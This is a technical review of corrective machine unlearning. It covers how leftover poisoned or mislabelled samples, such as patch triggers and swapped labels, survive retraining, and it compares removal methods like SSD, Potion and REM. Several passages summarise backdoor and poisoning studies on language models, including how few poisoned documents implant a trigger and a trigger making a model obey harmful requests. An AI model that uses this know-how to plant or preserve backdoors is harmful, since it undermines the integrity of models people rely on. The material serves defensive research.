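Goel and colleagues point out that any method claiming to handle arbitrary forget sets must pass the confusion test, because samples with swapped labels are one possible forget set and any confusion that survives could only have come from them. They add that passing does not guarantee complete removal. SCRUB, for example, nearly matched retraining on swapped labels but failed to remove Pawelczyk and colleagues' targeted poisons. A planted error reveals only the kind of effect that the tester planted, so all of these tests would miss the traces that Hsu and colleagues found around clean forget samples, which arise without any corrupted data.

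It is also unclear what score should count as a pass. The retrained network is the obvious reference, but its score varies from run to run. In the small experiment with SCRUB, the standard deviation over three runs was 4.2 confused images for retraining and 7.5 for SCRUB, so a real difference of several images could easily have gone unnoticed.

Planting an error requires training a new network that contains it, so the test evaluates the removal method, not the network the engineer wants to repair. Since results vary so much with the kind of error, the planted error should resemble the real one. For the photographs with the yellow square, that means another small mark with another wrong label, on a similar number of images. For a careless annotator's errors, swapping labels between two similar classes would be closer. The method should also receive a realistic share of the planted samples.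 If the engineer has probably found only 100 of 500 bad photographs, giving the method every planted sample will overstate how well it works.

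## When some of the bad samples are still in the data

A search through a large dataset seldom finds every bad sample. The discovery rate is the share of bad samples that someone has found and placed in the forget set. If an engineer has found 100 of the 500 photographs with the yellow square, the discovery rate is 20%. The harm from missed samples after retraining depends on the kind of error, and for some errors finding 80% of the bad samples is hardly better than finding none.

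### Retraining at different discovery rates

The main evidence comes from *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, by several of the researchers who devised the interclass confusion test. They planted two kinds of error. For the first, they took some training images, turned 0.3% of each image's pixels white in the bottom right corner (about three pixels in a CIFAR-10 image), and labelled them all class 0. For the second, they swapped labels as before, on half of the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and half of the maples and oaks in CIFAR-100.

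| Dataset | Network | Images with the white patch | Images with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 | 500 (1%) | 5,000 (10%) |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28x10 | 500 (1%) | 500 (1%) |
| PCam | WideResNet-28x10 | 1% | none |

PCam is a collection of lymph node scans, which the network sorts by whether they contain cancer.

For each error, the researchers randomly chose 10% to 100% of the planted samples as the forget set, in steps of ten percentage points, and retrained without it. This simulates a developer who checks a random part of the dataset and finds every bad sample in that part. The researchers then measured accuracy on unseen images with the patch for one error, and on unseen images of the two swapped classes for the other.

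Accuracy rose steadily with the discovery rate when the labels were swapped, but with the patch, retraining did not help until the discovery rate passed about 80%. Only 1% of the training data carried the patch, yet even after 400 of the 500 patched images were removed, the new network still learned from the remaining 100 to assign patched images to class 0. The trends were similar when 0.2% or 2% of the images were patched. On PCam, retraining also did poorly until the forget set held most of the patched scans.

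Retraining therefore removes the learned patch pattern only when the forget set contains nearly all the patched samples, and a method that merely imitates retraining can't be expected to do better.

### Why one error fades and the other does not

A short calculation, which does not come from the paper, suggests a reason for the difference. Suppose that *b* bad samples share a feature the network can recognise, and that *c* correctly labelled samples have the same feature. At a discovery rate of *d*, the share of wrong labels left among the samples with that feature is

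w = (1 − d)b / [(1 − d)b + c].

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of cats, so swapping half of their labels gives 2,500 wrongly labelled images (*b*) and 2,500 correctly labelled ones (*c*). Deleting 80% of the wrongly labelled images leaves 500 among 3,000, or about 17%. The patch appears on 500 wrongly labelled images and no correctly labelled ones, so *b* is 500 and *c* is zero. Deleting 400 of the patched images leaves 100, all with the wrong label.

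| Discovery rate | Cats still labelled "dog" | Share of remaining cats | Patched images left | Share of them with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,500 | 50% | 500 | 100% |
| 50% | 1,250 | 33% | 250 | 100% |
| 80% | 500 | 17% | 100 | 100% |
| 90% | 250 | 9% | 50 | 100% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 0 | – |

If the network reproduces the proportions in its training data, as Nakkiran and Bansal conjectured, the confusion between cats and dogs should fall gradually, roughly following the third column, and it did fall gradually. Among patched images, the proportion with the wrong label never changes. The network either has too few of them to learn the patch, or it learns the patch and applies the wrong label at the full rate. The effect should disappear suddenly, at a point that depends on how many patched images the network needs to learn the patch.

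If that number is *m*, the discovery rate has to exceed 1 − m/b. With m = 100, an engineer would have to find more than 80% of 500 patched images, but more than 99% of 10,000. A high discovery rate is therefore little comfort if the attacker planted many samples. (The true value of *m* will vary with the network, the mark and the data.)

Removing correctly labelled samples lowers *c*, so the same formula implies that deletion can also reveal an effect those samples had masked.

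Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, describe the difference in terms of regularity, which is how much the bad samples have in common. They classify removal tasks by discovery rate and regularity together, and argue that discovery rate alone doesn't explain which methods fail. To measure regularity they recommend the consistency score, which they adapt from earlier work on ordinary training data. In the notation of the memorisation score, it is

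C(x, y) = average over n of P[f(x) = y ; f ∼ A(Dₙ∖(x, y))].

Here x is the input of a bad sample, y is its wrong label, and Dₙ is training data containing a random *n* of the bad samples. The average is over values of *n* from zero to the full number of bad samples. In practice, one leaves out a bad sample, trains networks with some of the others still in the data, and counts how often the networks still give the missing sample its wrong label.

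The consistency score is near zero for a random labelling mistake, because the mistake cannot be predicted from the others. It is close to 1 for a photograph with the yellow square, if a few dozen marked photographs are enough to teach the pattern. The consistency score is closely related to the second term of the memorisation score, so bad samples that score high on consistency tend to score low on memorisation.

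Schoepf and colleagues tested random label changes (low regularity), interclass confusion (medium) and the patch (high). They used ten discovery rates, two kinds of network, and both CIFAR-10 and a collection of house-number images. When only some of the bad samples had been discovered, retraining failed more abruptly as regularity increased. They explain this by saying that a few regular samples in the retain set are enough to teach the shared pattern again, whereas random errors harm only the predictions for the mislabelled samples themselves. The claim about random errors is a little too strong, since they also reduce accuracy on unseen images somewhat. But that damage is spread thinly, and it should shrink as more of the errors are deleted.

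The swapped cats also resemble one another, and their errors all go in the same direction. According to the dilution calculation, the 2,500 correctly labelled cats weaken the effect of the swapped cats that remain after a partial deletion, whereas nothing comparable in the data counteracts the patch.

### Number or share

Adding clean data shouldn't protect a network much if a certain number of marked samples is enough for it to learn a pattern. But if the marked samples have to make up a certain share of the data, a few left in an enormous dataset should be harmless. This distinction matters most for language models, whose training data can run to trillions of tokens.

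Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main runs, each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

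The researchers measured success by how much perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose when they added the trigger to a prompt. At a rise of 50, the output is noticeably gibberish. With 250 or 500 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet they worked about equally well in both.

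These runs can also be read as a test of what happens when someone finds only some of the poisoned documents and retrains without them. If an attacker planted 500, finding half would leave 250, and the trigger still worked at that number. Finding 80% would leave 100, and the trigger failed. The threshold here lies between 100 and 250 documents, so an attacker who had planted 10,000 would still succeed after a search that found 97% of them, because 300 would remain.

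Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. For a given number of poisoned samples, raising the number of harmless samples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

This result is limited because Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and did not check whether triggers planted in pretraining would survive later safety training. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on only clean text slowly weakened this effect. More complex behaviour may also need more poisoned data. In a single-run experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoning 0.01% or less of the data had almost no effect.

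Harm that doesn't depend on a trigger seems to follow the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of a language model's training tokens and measured how much worse the model became on clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was approximately

Δ(ε) ≈ C·ε^a,

where the constant C and the exponent a change with model size and length of training. Under such a law every deletion brings some benefit. If a were 1, removing 80% of the corrupted text would remove 80% of the damage, and if a were 0.5 it would remove about 55%. The corrupted fractions were larger than those in attack studies, because the aim was to measure general damage.

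A slanted opinion also weakens gradually as the share of poisoned data falls. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment that added text in the style of public discussions, favouring one of two entities, to the training data. A model with 65 million parameters, trained on clean text, preferred that entity 55.3% of the time. Poisoning 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% of the tokens raised this by 3.0, 9.5 and 18.6 percentage points. Cutting the poisoned share a hundredfold therefore weakened the effect only about sixfold. For a model of one size, the number of poisoned texts rises with their share, so these figures don't show which of the two matters.

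The formula for *w* could reconcile these results, though none of the papers tests this. No clean document contains an attacker's trigger, so clean text can't counteract what the model learns about it, and the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents. But clean text mentions the entities that propaganda favours and shows what ordinary language looks like, so in those cases the share of poisoned documents should matter too.

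Adding clean data can strengthen a trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits. The training data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified 9.8% of unseen, patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%.

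The likely reason is that every digit from 0 to 4 in the first network's training data had a patch, so the network could learn to predict "7" from the shapes of the digits. With the added images, only the patch could account for the label. In a related experiment, a name in the prompt was meant to trigger a language model to answer in German. With 30,000 training samples, the trigger worked 58.7% of the time when 30% of the samples were poisoned, and never when all of them were. Replacing part of a heavily poisoned set with clean samples of the same kind could therefore make the trigger work more often. This won't happen in most datasets, because they already contain plenty of clean samples of the same kind.

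### Searching from the samples already found

If a few leftover samples can teach the pattern again, the engineer has to find more of them. An obvious way is to look for training samples that resemble the ones already found. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when similar samples are left in the training data.

Xu and colleagues built versions of three image collections in which chosen target images had several altered copies. The copies were fairly loose. In the MNIST version, most pairs had a cosine similarity (a measure of pixel resemblance that is 1 for identical pictures) below 0.8. They then retrained a network without a target and used a reconstruction attack, which tries to recover training images from a finished network. The attack still recovered something close to the target when similar images had remained in the training data, but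 not when the data had contained none.

For text, they fine-tuned language models on questions and answers about harmful topics, including 50 paraphrases of each question-answer pair they planned to remove. They then applied eight removal methods to the target pairs only, and measured how many words the models' answers shared with the correct ones. With seven of the methods, the answers to the paraphrases stayed closer to the correct text than they had been before fine-tuning. The eighth damaged the model so badly that it could no longer answer. Answers to the target questions were also nearly always closer to the original text when the training data had included paraphrases.

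Retraining is the reference for sample-level removal, so it can't fall short of that aim. Yet Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining falls short of the original definition of unlearning, which they take to mean removing all of a sample's influence. Their experiments show that a sample's neighbours can also contain information about it, as did the near-duplicates that Meeus and colleagues found. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to remove a fact or a pattern. The image evidence is thin because it rests on three targets in each collection.

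Xu and colleagues also trained models on the targets alone, with no paraphrases, and then removed the targets. The models still answered the paraphrased questions better than they had before fine-tuning. Their explanation is that the methods had failed to remove similar training samples, but this experiment had none. It seems more likely that the methods had removed only part of what the targets had taught.

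Their remedy for images is to delete every training image whose pixel similarity to the target exceeds a threshold, and then retrain. This suits altered copies of one picture, but it would work badly for the yellow square, because the images most similar to a marked cat are probably other cats in the same pose, nearly all of them clean. The search needs a similarity measure that responds to whatever the bad samples share.

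The engineer could try to learn such a measure by training a second classifier to separate the known bad samples from the rest. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* lists three things that decide whether this can work: how many bad samples are known, how many numbers describe each sample, and how complicated the difference between bad and clean samples is. Learning theory provides lower bounds on the error when the known set is small. A standard one concerns a family of classifiers with VC dimension v, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For any learning method and any number *m* of labelled samples, there is some distribution of data on which the method has at least a 1% chance of an error rate above

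(v − 1) / (32m).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so linear classifiers on these images have a VC dimension of 3,073. With 500 known bad samples and 500 known clean ones, the bound on the error rate is 9.6%. An error rate that high would mean 4,800 wrong decisions over 50,000 images, nearly ten times the number of bad samples.

The bound describes the worst case, and a white patch always in the same corner is much easier to find. But an attacker can choose a mark that is hard to detect, and then no method is guaranteed to find the other bad samples from a small known set. The engineer's position is also worse than the bound assumes, because some of the supposedly clean samples may be undiscovered bad ones.

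### Searching from a misclassified input

Often the first sign of trouble is a misclassified input, and nobody has yet identified any bad training samples. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind *MUBox*) starts from one such input and uses influence functions to work back to the training data in six steps.

1. Take one input that the network misclassifies because of the attack, together with the wrong label.
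2. Estimate the influence of every training sample on that prediction.
3. Give the input a random label and alter the image, for example by blurring it, rotating it or changing its colours. Estimate all the influences again.
4. Repeat this with many different alterations.
5. Flag a training sample if its influence drops by more than a set amount under nearly all of them.
6. Remove the flagged samples, by retraining or another method.

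The alterations remove the association between the attack and the wrong answer, so the influence of the poisoned samples should drop sharply. A clean sample's influence may drop under some alterations, but rarely under nearly all of them. The size of the estimates doesn't have to be accurate, which helps because influence functions often give inaccurate sizes.

Li and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18 with three attacks. The first adds a faint pattern across the whole image and changes the label. The second, Witches' Brew, is a targeted poison like those Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, and leaves the labels correct. The third is the corner patch. The last column of the table below gives approximate numbers calculated from the other columns.

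| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images | Share found | Share of flagged images that were poisoned | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 500 | 100% | 13.3% | 3,800 |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 500 | 19.4% | 3.3% | 2,900 |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 500 | 99.1% | 17.6% | 2,800 |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 125 | 100% | 2.9% | 4,300 |
| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 125 | 62.4% | 2.1% | 3,700 |
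| CIFAR-100, patch | 350 | 96.9% | 37.3% | 900 |

Retraining without the flagged images brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases. The best of the five other detection methods achieved this in three. Most of the flagged images were clean, but removing them lowered accuracy only slightly, presumably because tens of thousands of similar images remained. In a small dataset, or for a rare group within a large one, removing the same number of clean images could seriously reduce accuracy.

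The attacks differed in what share of the poisoned images the search had to find. According to Li and colleagues, retraining removed the faint pattern only if nearly all of the poisoned images were gone. They describe the patch as easier to remove, with a success rate that depended on how many patched images the search had found. This is less abrupt than the sudden change at 80% in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, perhaps because the networks and patches differed. The patch also needed 350 images to work on CIFAR-100, while 125 were enough for the other attacks, which fits the idea that an attack needs a minimum number of images.

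For the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, deleting the 19.4% of poisoned images that the method had found stopped the attack completely, while deleting the other 80.6% left it working every time. On CIFAR-100, the method found 62.4% of the poisoned images, and the outcomes were the same. Li and colleagues infer that only a few of the poisoned images make the attack work. If so, finding a small share of the poisoned images can be enough if it includes those few, whereas a random sample of the same size would probably miss some of them.

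The comparison isn't quite even, however, because the first deletion also removed a few thousand clean images, all chosen for their influence on the prediction, while the second removed only poisoned ones. Removing the clean images may account for some of the success. The attack also targets a single test image, so the result is weak evidence about patterns that affect thousands of inputs.

Starting from a misclassified input seems to be safer than starting from a known bad sample. When Li and colleagues started from a poisoned training image to find the Witches' Brew poison, the method found only 8.4% of it on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded every time. On CIFAR-100 it found 84.0% and stopped the attack. Using several misclassified inputs reduced false alarms. On Imagenette, which has larger photographs, the share of flagged images that carried the patch rose from 49.0% with one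 input to 66.7% with five, and was about the same with ten.

### Deleting part of an unwanted group

Sometimes the bad samples form a recognisable group, such as all comments containing certain insults, and deleting every one of them would be costly. The question then is how few deletions are enough. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, set two conditions on the edited data. Let p₁ be the distribution of the unwanted data, p₂ that of the data worth keeping, and p that of the data after deletion. They require

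KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second distribution describes data from the first. It is zero when the two are the same. The edited data must have a divergence of at least α from the unwanted data and at most ε from the data worth keeping.

For bell curves with the same spread, Allouah and colleagues work out exactly which pairs of thresholds are possible. The smallest ε for a given α is

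ε = (√α − √KL(p₁ ‖ p₂))², for α ≥ KL(p₁ ‖ p₂).

Suppose the two curves have a spread of 1 and means of 0 and 2, so that KL(p₁ ‖ p₂) is 2. Setting p equal to p₂ gives α = 2 and ε = 0. Reaching α = 4.5 requires moving the mean of the edited data to 3, past the mean of the data worth keeping, which raises ε to 0.5.

Unwanted samples can be deleted at random or selectively, starting with those furthest from the average of the good data. When the distributions of good and unwanted data are close, keeping the drift within ε requires deleting a share 1 − √ε of the unwanted samples at random, but only 1 − ε^(1/4) selectively, ignoring constants. With ε = 0.01, these shares are 90% and 68%.

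Selective deletion also did better in the experiments. The table gives the share of the unwanted samples that Allouah and colleagues had to delete to halve their measure of the unwanted group's effect.

| Unwanted group | Random deletion | Selective deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, close to the good data | 65% | 18% |
| Artificial data, far from the good data | 65% | 50% |
| Spam text messages | 90% | 75% |
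| CIFAR-10 cats | 80% | 50% |

The selective figures use the scoring rule that worked best on each dataset, which makes them look somewhat better than they should. On a dataset of toxic comments, the model's ability to recognise profane comments hardly changed until about 80% of the profane training comments had been removed.

Halving an effect is a modest goal, because an attack that works half of the time can still do harm. The theory also fits a single bell curve to all the remaining data, so the good samples automatically dilute the leftover bad ones by pulling the average towards themselves. A deep network that can recognise a yellow square doesn't average the marked photographs with the others, so these formulas probably don't apply to it. Both ways of deleting can reduce the number of deletions, but they assume that someone has already identified the unwanted samples, and they don't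 find any that were missed.

Allouah and colleagues prove that the thresholds also limit how a model trained on the edited data will behave. Its expected loss on the unwanted data exceeds the best achievable loss by at least α − δ, where δ is the part of the divergence that comes from the inputs alone. If the unwanted data differ from the edited data mainly in their inputs, and little in how the labels depend on those inputs, this guaranteed excess loss can fall to zero.

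Pandey and Kulkarni (2026), in *Statistical Unlearning of Distributions*, replace the divergences with a guessing game. A tester receives data and has to decide which of two distributions they came from. For each rate of false alarms that one allows, the trade-off function T gives the lowest achievable rate of missed detections, so a lower curve means that the distributions are easier to tell apart. The conditions become

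T(p, p₁) ≤ f_d and T(p, p₂) ≥ f_c,

where f_d and f_c are reference curves that the user chooses. For instance, f_d could describe two bell curves with a spread of 1 whose means are 2 apart, and f_c two whose means are 0.1 apart. Given one sample and even odds, the best tester would then be right at least 84% of the time when the choice is between edited and unwanted data, and at most 52% of the time when it is between edited data and the data worth keeping.

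Meeting these conditions also guarantees the divergence conditions, with α = 2 and ε = 0.005 in this example. Pandey and Kulkarni extend the analysis to bell curves in any number of dimensions and to several other families of distributions. They also prove that neither random nor selective deletion reaches the theoretical optimum. For one-dimensional bell curves that lie far apart, selective deletion comes closer to the optimum than random deletion.

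## Choosing a removal method

Retraining won't repair the network if the engineer has found only 100 of the 500 photographs with the yellow square, and any method that keeps training on the remaining data has the same problem. A method that uses only the known bad samples avoids this, but can easily damage what else the network has learned. The choice also depends on the kind of error, because networks store a random wrong label differently from a repeated mark.

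### Training on the remaining data

The simplest method is to fine-tune the network on the retain set, which means continuing ordinary training without the forget set. This suits wrong labels better than triggers, because correctly labelled samples contradict the wrong labels, while clean images don't contradict a trigger.

*Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of error on the image encoder of CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and captions. After training on CIFAR-10 with 60% of the labels replaced at random, the encoder had a test accuracy of 51.9%. Fine-tuning it on correctly labelled images, 2% of the original training data, raised this to 94.2%, compared with 98.4% for a network trained only on the clean samples. When the training data contained a patch trigger instead, the attack still worked on 100% of patched images after the same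 fine-tuning.

SCRUB and Bad Teacher also train on the retain set. Both use distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of another, called the teacher. SCRUB alternates between pushing the network away from its original outputs on the forget set and preserving them on the retain set. If the retain set still contains marked photographs, each pass over it can restore the trigger.

SCRUB also has no information about the correct label. In a ten-class task, moving a marked cat away from "truck" leaves nine possible labels, but in a two-class task it leaves only the correct one. This may be why, in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, SCRUB did well against the white patch on lymph node scans even when few of the patched scans had been found. Fine-tuning and Bad Teacher did as poorly as retraining in that setting.

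Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set and the original network on the remaining data, the retain set. Random outputs don't teach the correct label, and imitating the original network on the retain set preserves its mistakes on any bad samples there. In the same paper's CIFAR experiments, Bad Teacher did badly against both the patch and the swapped labels.

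### Pushing against the known bad samples

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set. It doesn't use the retain set, so it can't relearn a pattern from undetected bad samples there. But the loss can rise without limit, and the parameters that produce the wrong answers also help produce right ones.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which comes from work on language models, weakens the push as the loss grows. The version that Schoepf and colleagues adapted for image classifiers raises the quantity

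N = (2/β) · log[1 + (L / L_ref)^β],

where L is the loss on the forget set, L_ref is the loss of the network before removal, and β is a setting that they keep at 1. The gradient of N is then 2∇L / (L + L_ref), so the same ∇L moves the parameters less and less as L rises. Plain gradient ascent has no such brake.

Both methods took about 0.2% of the original training time in Schoepf and colleagues' experiments, but neither repairs the damage it does to the model. Gradient ascent was worse at removing the effects of random wrong labels than those of a shared trigger. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that information about random errors is spread over more parameters, so erasing it does more damage.

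### Weakening the parameters that carry a trigger

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) changes a network's parameters directly, without further training. For each parameter θᵢ, it estimates how sensitive the loss on the forget set is to that parameter (uᵢ), and how sensitive the loss on the training data as a whole is (vᵢ). It then applies the rule

θᵢ → min(λ·vᵢ/uᵢ, 1) · θᵢ, if uᵢ > α·vᵢ,

and leaves all other parameters alone. The threshold α decides which parameters to weaken, and λ decides how much. With the illustrative settings α = 50 and λ = 1, a parameter 800 times as important to the forget set as to the training data shrinks to 1/800 of its value. One with a ratio of 20 doesn't change.

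In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, SSD removed the effect of the white patch when the forget set held only 10% of the patched images, but it completely failed on swapped labels. A few parameters had uᵢ/vᵢ ratios far above the rest for the patch, up to about 800, while no ratio reached 200 for the swapped labels.

These ratios may explain why so few patched images were enough. A patch that always comes with the same label is a feature of its own, and a few parameters can connect it to that label. The 50 known images contain the same patch as the 450 undiscovered ones, so they identify the same parameters. The missed images can't restore the connection, because SSD does no further training. They count towards vᵢ, but they make up less than 1% of the data, so they hardly affect the average.

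Swapping labels changes how the network represents cats and dogs in general. The parameters involved also matter to correctly labelled cats and dogs, and probably to other animals, so few of them stand out. A threshold low enough to catch them would also catch many parameters that the network needs.

Even when SSD removes the trigger, it can lower accuracy on unaffected images. Averaged over discovery rates, the drop was 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on CIFAR-100. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) developed a successor, Potion, that does less damage. They attribute part of SSD's damage to parameters whose importance to the whole training set it wrongly estimates as nearly zero. Dividing by such a small number produces a huge ratio, so SSD weakens a parameter that the network needs. Potion calculates importance from the length of the network's output vector instead of the squared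 length, which produces fewer extreme values.

Potion also chooses the threshold α differently. It starts with a high α and lowers it step by step, stopping when accuracy on the forget set's recorded labels falls below 20% of its original value. Testing different values of α on the training data is misleading when some poisoned images are still in it, because their recorded labels are wrong. If an unlearning method gives 400 missed images their true labels, nearly all of them count as new errors. Potion doesn't aim for zero accuracy on the forget set because some marked images may really belong to the attacker's target class.

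Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup tested Potion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the images patched and between 10% and 100% of those patched images known. They compared accuracy on unseen patched images with that of a network retrained without any poison. On average, Potion reached 93.7% of the retrained network's accuracy, SSD 83.4%, retraining without the known poisoned images 40.7%, and the original network 18.2%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points with Potion and 5.7 with SSD. With only one poisoned image known, Potion reached 68.0%, while SSD had no effect. On CIFAR-10 with 500 patched images, Potion took 11.3 seconds and retraining took 141.1 seconds.

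These results are all for triggers. Using Potion to remove random wrong labels can ruin the network, because no small group of parameters stores those labels and the search keeps weakening more parameters until the network forgets them.

### Giving samples their own neurons

Example-tied dropout takes effect during the original training. It divides each layer into shared neurons, which every sample uses, and memorisation neurons. Each sample uses only a fixed, random selection of the memorisation neurons (a fifth of them in Schoepf and colleagues' experiments). After training, the engineer switches off all the memorisation neurons.

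A random wrong label is hard for the shared neurons to learn because it conflicts with the labels of similar samples. The network can store it more easily in the neurons reserved for that sample, and switching those neurons off removes it. This method doesn't need a forget set, so it doesn't depend on the discovery rate.

A trigger appears in many samples with the same label, so the shared neurons learn it like any other useful feature, and it remains when the memorisation neurons are off. Example-tied dropout therefore removes random errors but leaves triggers, while SSD and Potion do the reverse. It also lowers clean accuracy by about two points, because fewer neurons are active during prediction than during training, and it doesn't help with a network already trained in the usual way.

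Where memorised samples are stored also matters for networks trained in the usual way. Some early studies placed memorisation in the last layers, but later work found it scattered across the network. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, compared both ideas as ways to choose which parameters to change during unlearning. Choosing whole layers without using the forget set gave either good removal or good accuracy, but not both. Their method, DEL, uses the forget set to identify critical parameters, then resets and fine-tunes them. It outperformed earlier methods of this type. Because DEL fine-tunes on the retain set, the network would probably relearn a trigger from undetected samples in that set.

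### Redirection for Erasing Memory

Schoepf and colleagues introduced Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM) along with their work on regularity. Training on the remaining data will bring the errors back, so REM is designed to make the network store them in a part that the engineer can then delete. The method has four steps.

1. **Expand.** Add new, randomly initialised parameters to the trained network. In an image network built from convolutions, this means adding channels to each convolutional layer.
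2. **Remove.** Apply NPO to the original part of the network, using only the forget set. Stop when accuracy on the forget set's wrong labels falls below 20%. This setting should be above chance, which is 10% for ten classes, but below the network's normal accuracy. The retain set plays no role here, so bad samples that nobody has found can't restore the error, but the network loses some of its accuracy.
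3. **Repair while redirecting.** Train the expanded network on all the training data, including the forget set with its wrong labels. Every sample passes through the whole original part and through a fixed, random fifth of the added neurons. The samples in the forget set all use the same fifth, so these neurons become a channel for the error. Meanwhile, keep applying NPO to the original part so that it doesn't learn the error again.
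4. **Drop.** Delete the added neurons and keep the original part.

Steps 2 and 3 alternate for up to ten epochs, a quarter of the length of the original training. Using the quantity N from above, step 3 minimises

N(whole expanded network, all training data) − N(original part, forget set).

Schoepf and colleagues write this expression with the opposite signs, which makes it a quantity to maximise. The first term trains the expanded network to fit every sample, including the bad ones, and the second keeps the original part from fitting the forget set.

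REM trains the network on wrong labels again so that the added neurons store the error. These neurons could also absorb useful knowledge, which the network would lose in the last step. Schoepf and colleagues argue that this rarely happens because the original part already contains that knowledge, and reusing it is easier than learning it again elsewhere. The error is easier to store in the added neurons because step 2 has removed it from the original part.

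Each marked photograph that nobody has found is assigned its own random fifth of the added neurons. On average, a fifth of these neurons also belong to the channel, and this overlap probably helps draw the trigger away from the original part of the network. A random wrong label can be stored in its own sample's neurons, as in example-tied dropout.

In an experiment with a trigger and half of the poisoned images known, the original part of the network initially gave 99.0% of the poisoned training images their wrong label. After five epochs this fell to about 10%, while the expanded network still fitted the wrong labels.

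### REM's results and their limits

Schoepf and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 bad samples. They averaged the results over three types of bad sample (random wrong labels, swapped labels and a trigger), each tested at ten discovery rates. The second column shows accuracy on the bad training samples, measured against their true labels.

| Method | Accuracy on corrupted inputs | Accuracy on clean test data | Time, relative to original training |
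|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 35.3% | 89.9% | – |
| Retraining without the forget set | 53.6% | 90.5% | about 100% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 49.1% | 90.7% | not reported |
| Bad Teacher | 46.2% | 90.2% | 24.7% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% | 14.0% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% | 9.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% | 0.2% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% | 0.2% |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 57.0% | 88.0% | no step after training |
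| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% | 10.7% |

REM corrected far more of the bad samples than retraining did, with the same accuracy on clean data. Gradient ascent, which was judged weak in earlier comparisons, also beat retraining on the corrupted inputs. But a method's average score can hide a complete failure on one kind of error. Potion, for example, did well on triggers, which it was designed for, but failed completely on another kind of error.

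Most of REM's gain over NPO alone comes from combining removal with repair. A version that fine-tuned on the retain set and kept applying NPO to the original part, but did no redirecting, reached 77.3% on corrupted inputs. Redirection adds about four points on average, though it may add much more for a trigger with few known samples, where relearning is the main danger.

The networks in the table had half the usual capacity, which already limits how much they can memorise. At full size, REM's accuracy on corrupted inputs was 65.4%, which is lower than the headline figure but still well above the 44.1% for retraining and 15.2% for no removal.

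With a vision transformer on house-number images, REM reached 84.7% on corrupted inputs and gradient ascent reached 80.3%. With 100 bad samples in Imagenette, a small collection of larger photographs, REM reached 76.0%, SCRUB 67.6% and retraining 65.9%. REM led in both cases, but by a smaller margin.

Accuracy on the bad training samples also measures different things for different errors. Schoepf and colleagues found that for triggers, it closely tracked accuracy on unseen corrupted images, so it indicates whether the network has lost the pattern. For random wrong labels, the two were only weakly related, and a high score mainly shows that the network no longer gives the memorised labels.

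The planted errors were simple, and the swap was milder than the one in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. If the 1,000 swapped labels were divided evenly between two CIFAR-10 classes, 90% of the images in each class kept their correct labels, compared with half in the earlier test. The results also come from small image datasets and a benchmark that REM's developers assembled. Other groups have since published methods, described below, for partly discovered errors, but those aren't independent replications of REM.

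### When a method has to teach

The failures on swapped labels suggest that an unlearning method must be able to teach a network as well as erase what it has learned. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup use "healing" for the stricter goal of getting the network to give the right answer in place of the wrong one.

Teaching is necessary when the bad samples kept the network from learning the right answer, as the swapped cats and dogs did, because weakening parameters can't supply the missing knowledge.

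Triggers are different because the network can usually recognise a cat, and the yellow square overrides that ability. Once the link between the square and "truck" is removed, the network can classify the cat correctly. Potion's results support this, since it corrected the predictions for most patched images without further training. The same reasoning applies to occasional random labelling errors if many similar images are labelled correctly.

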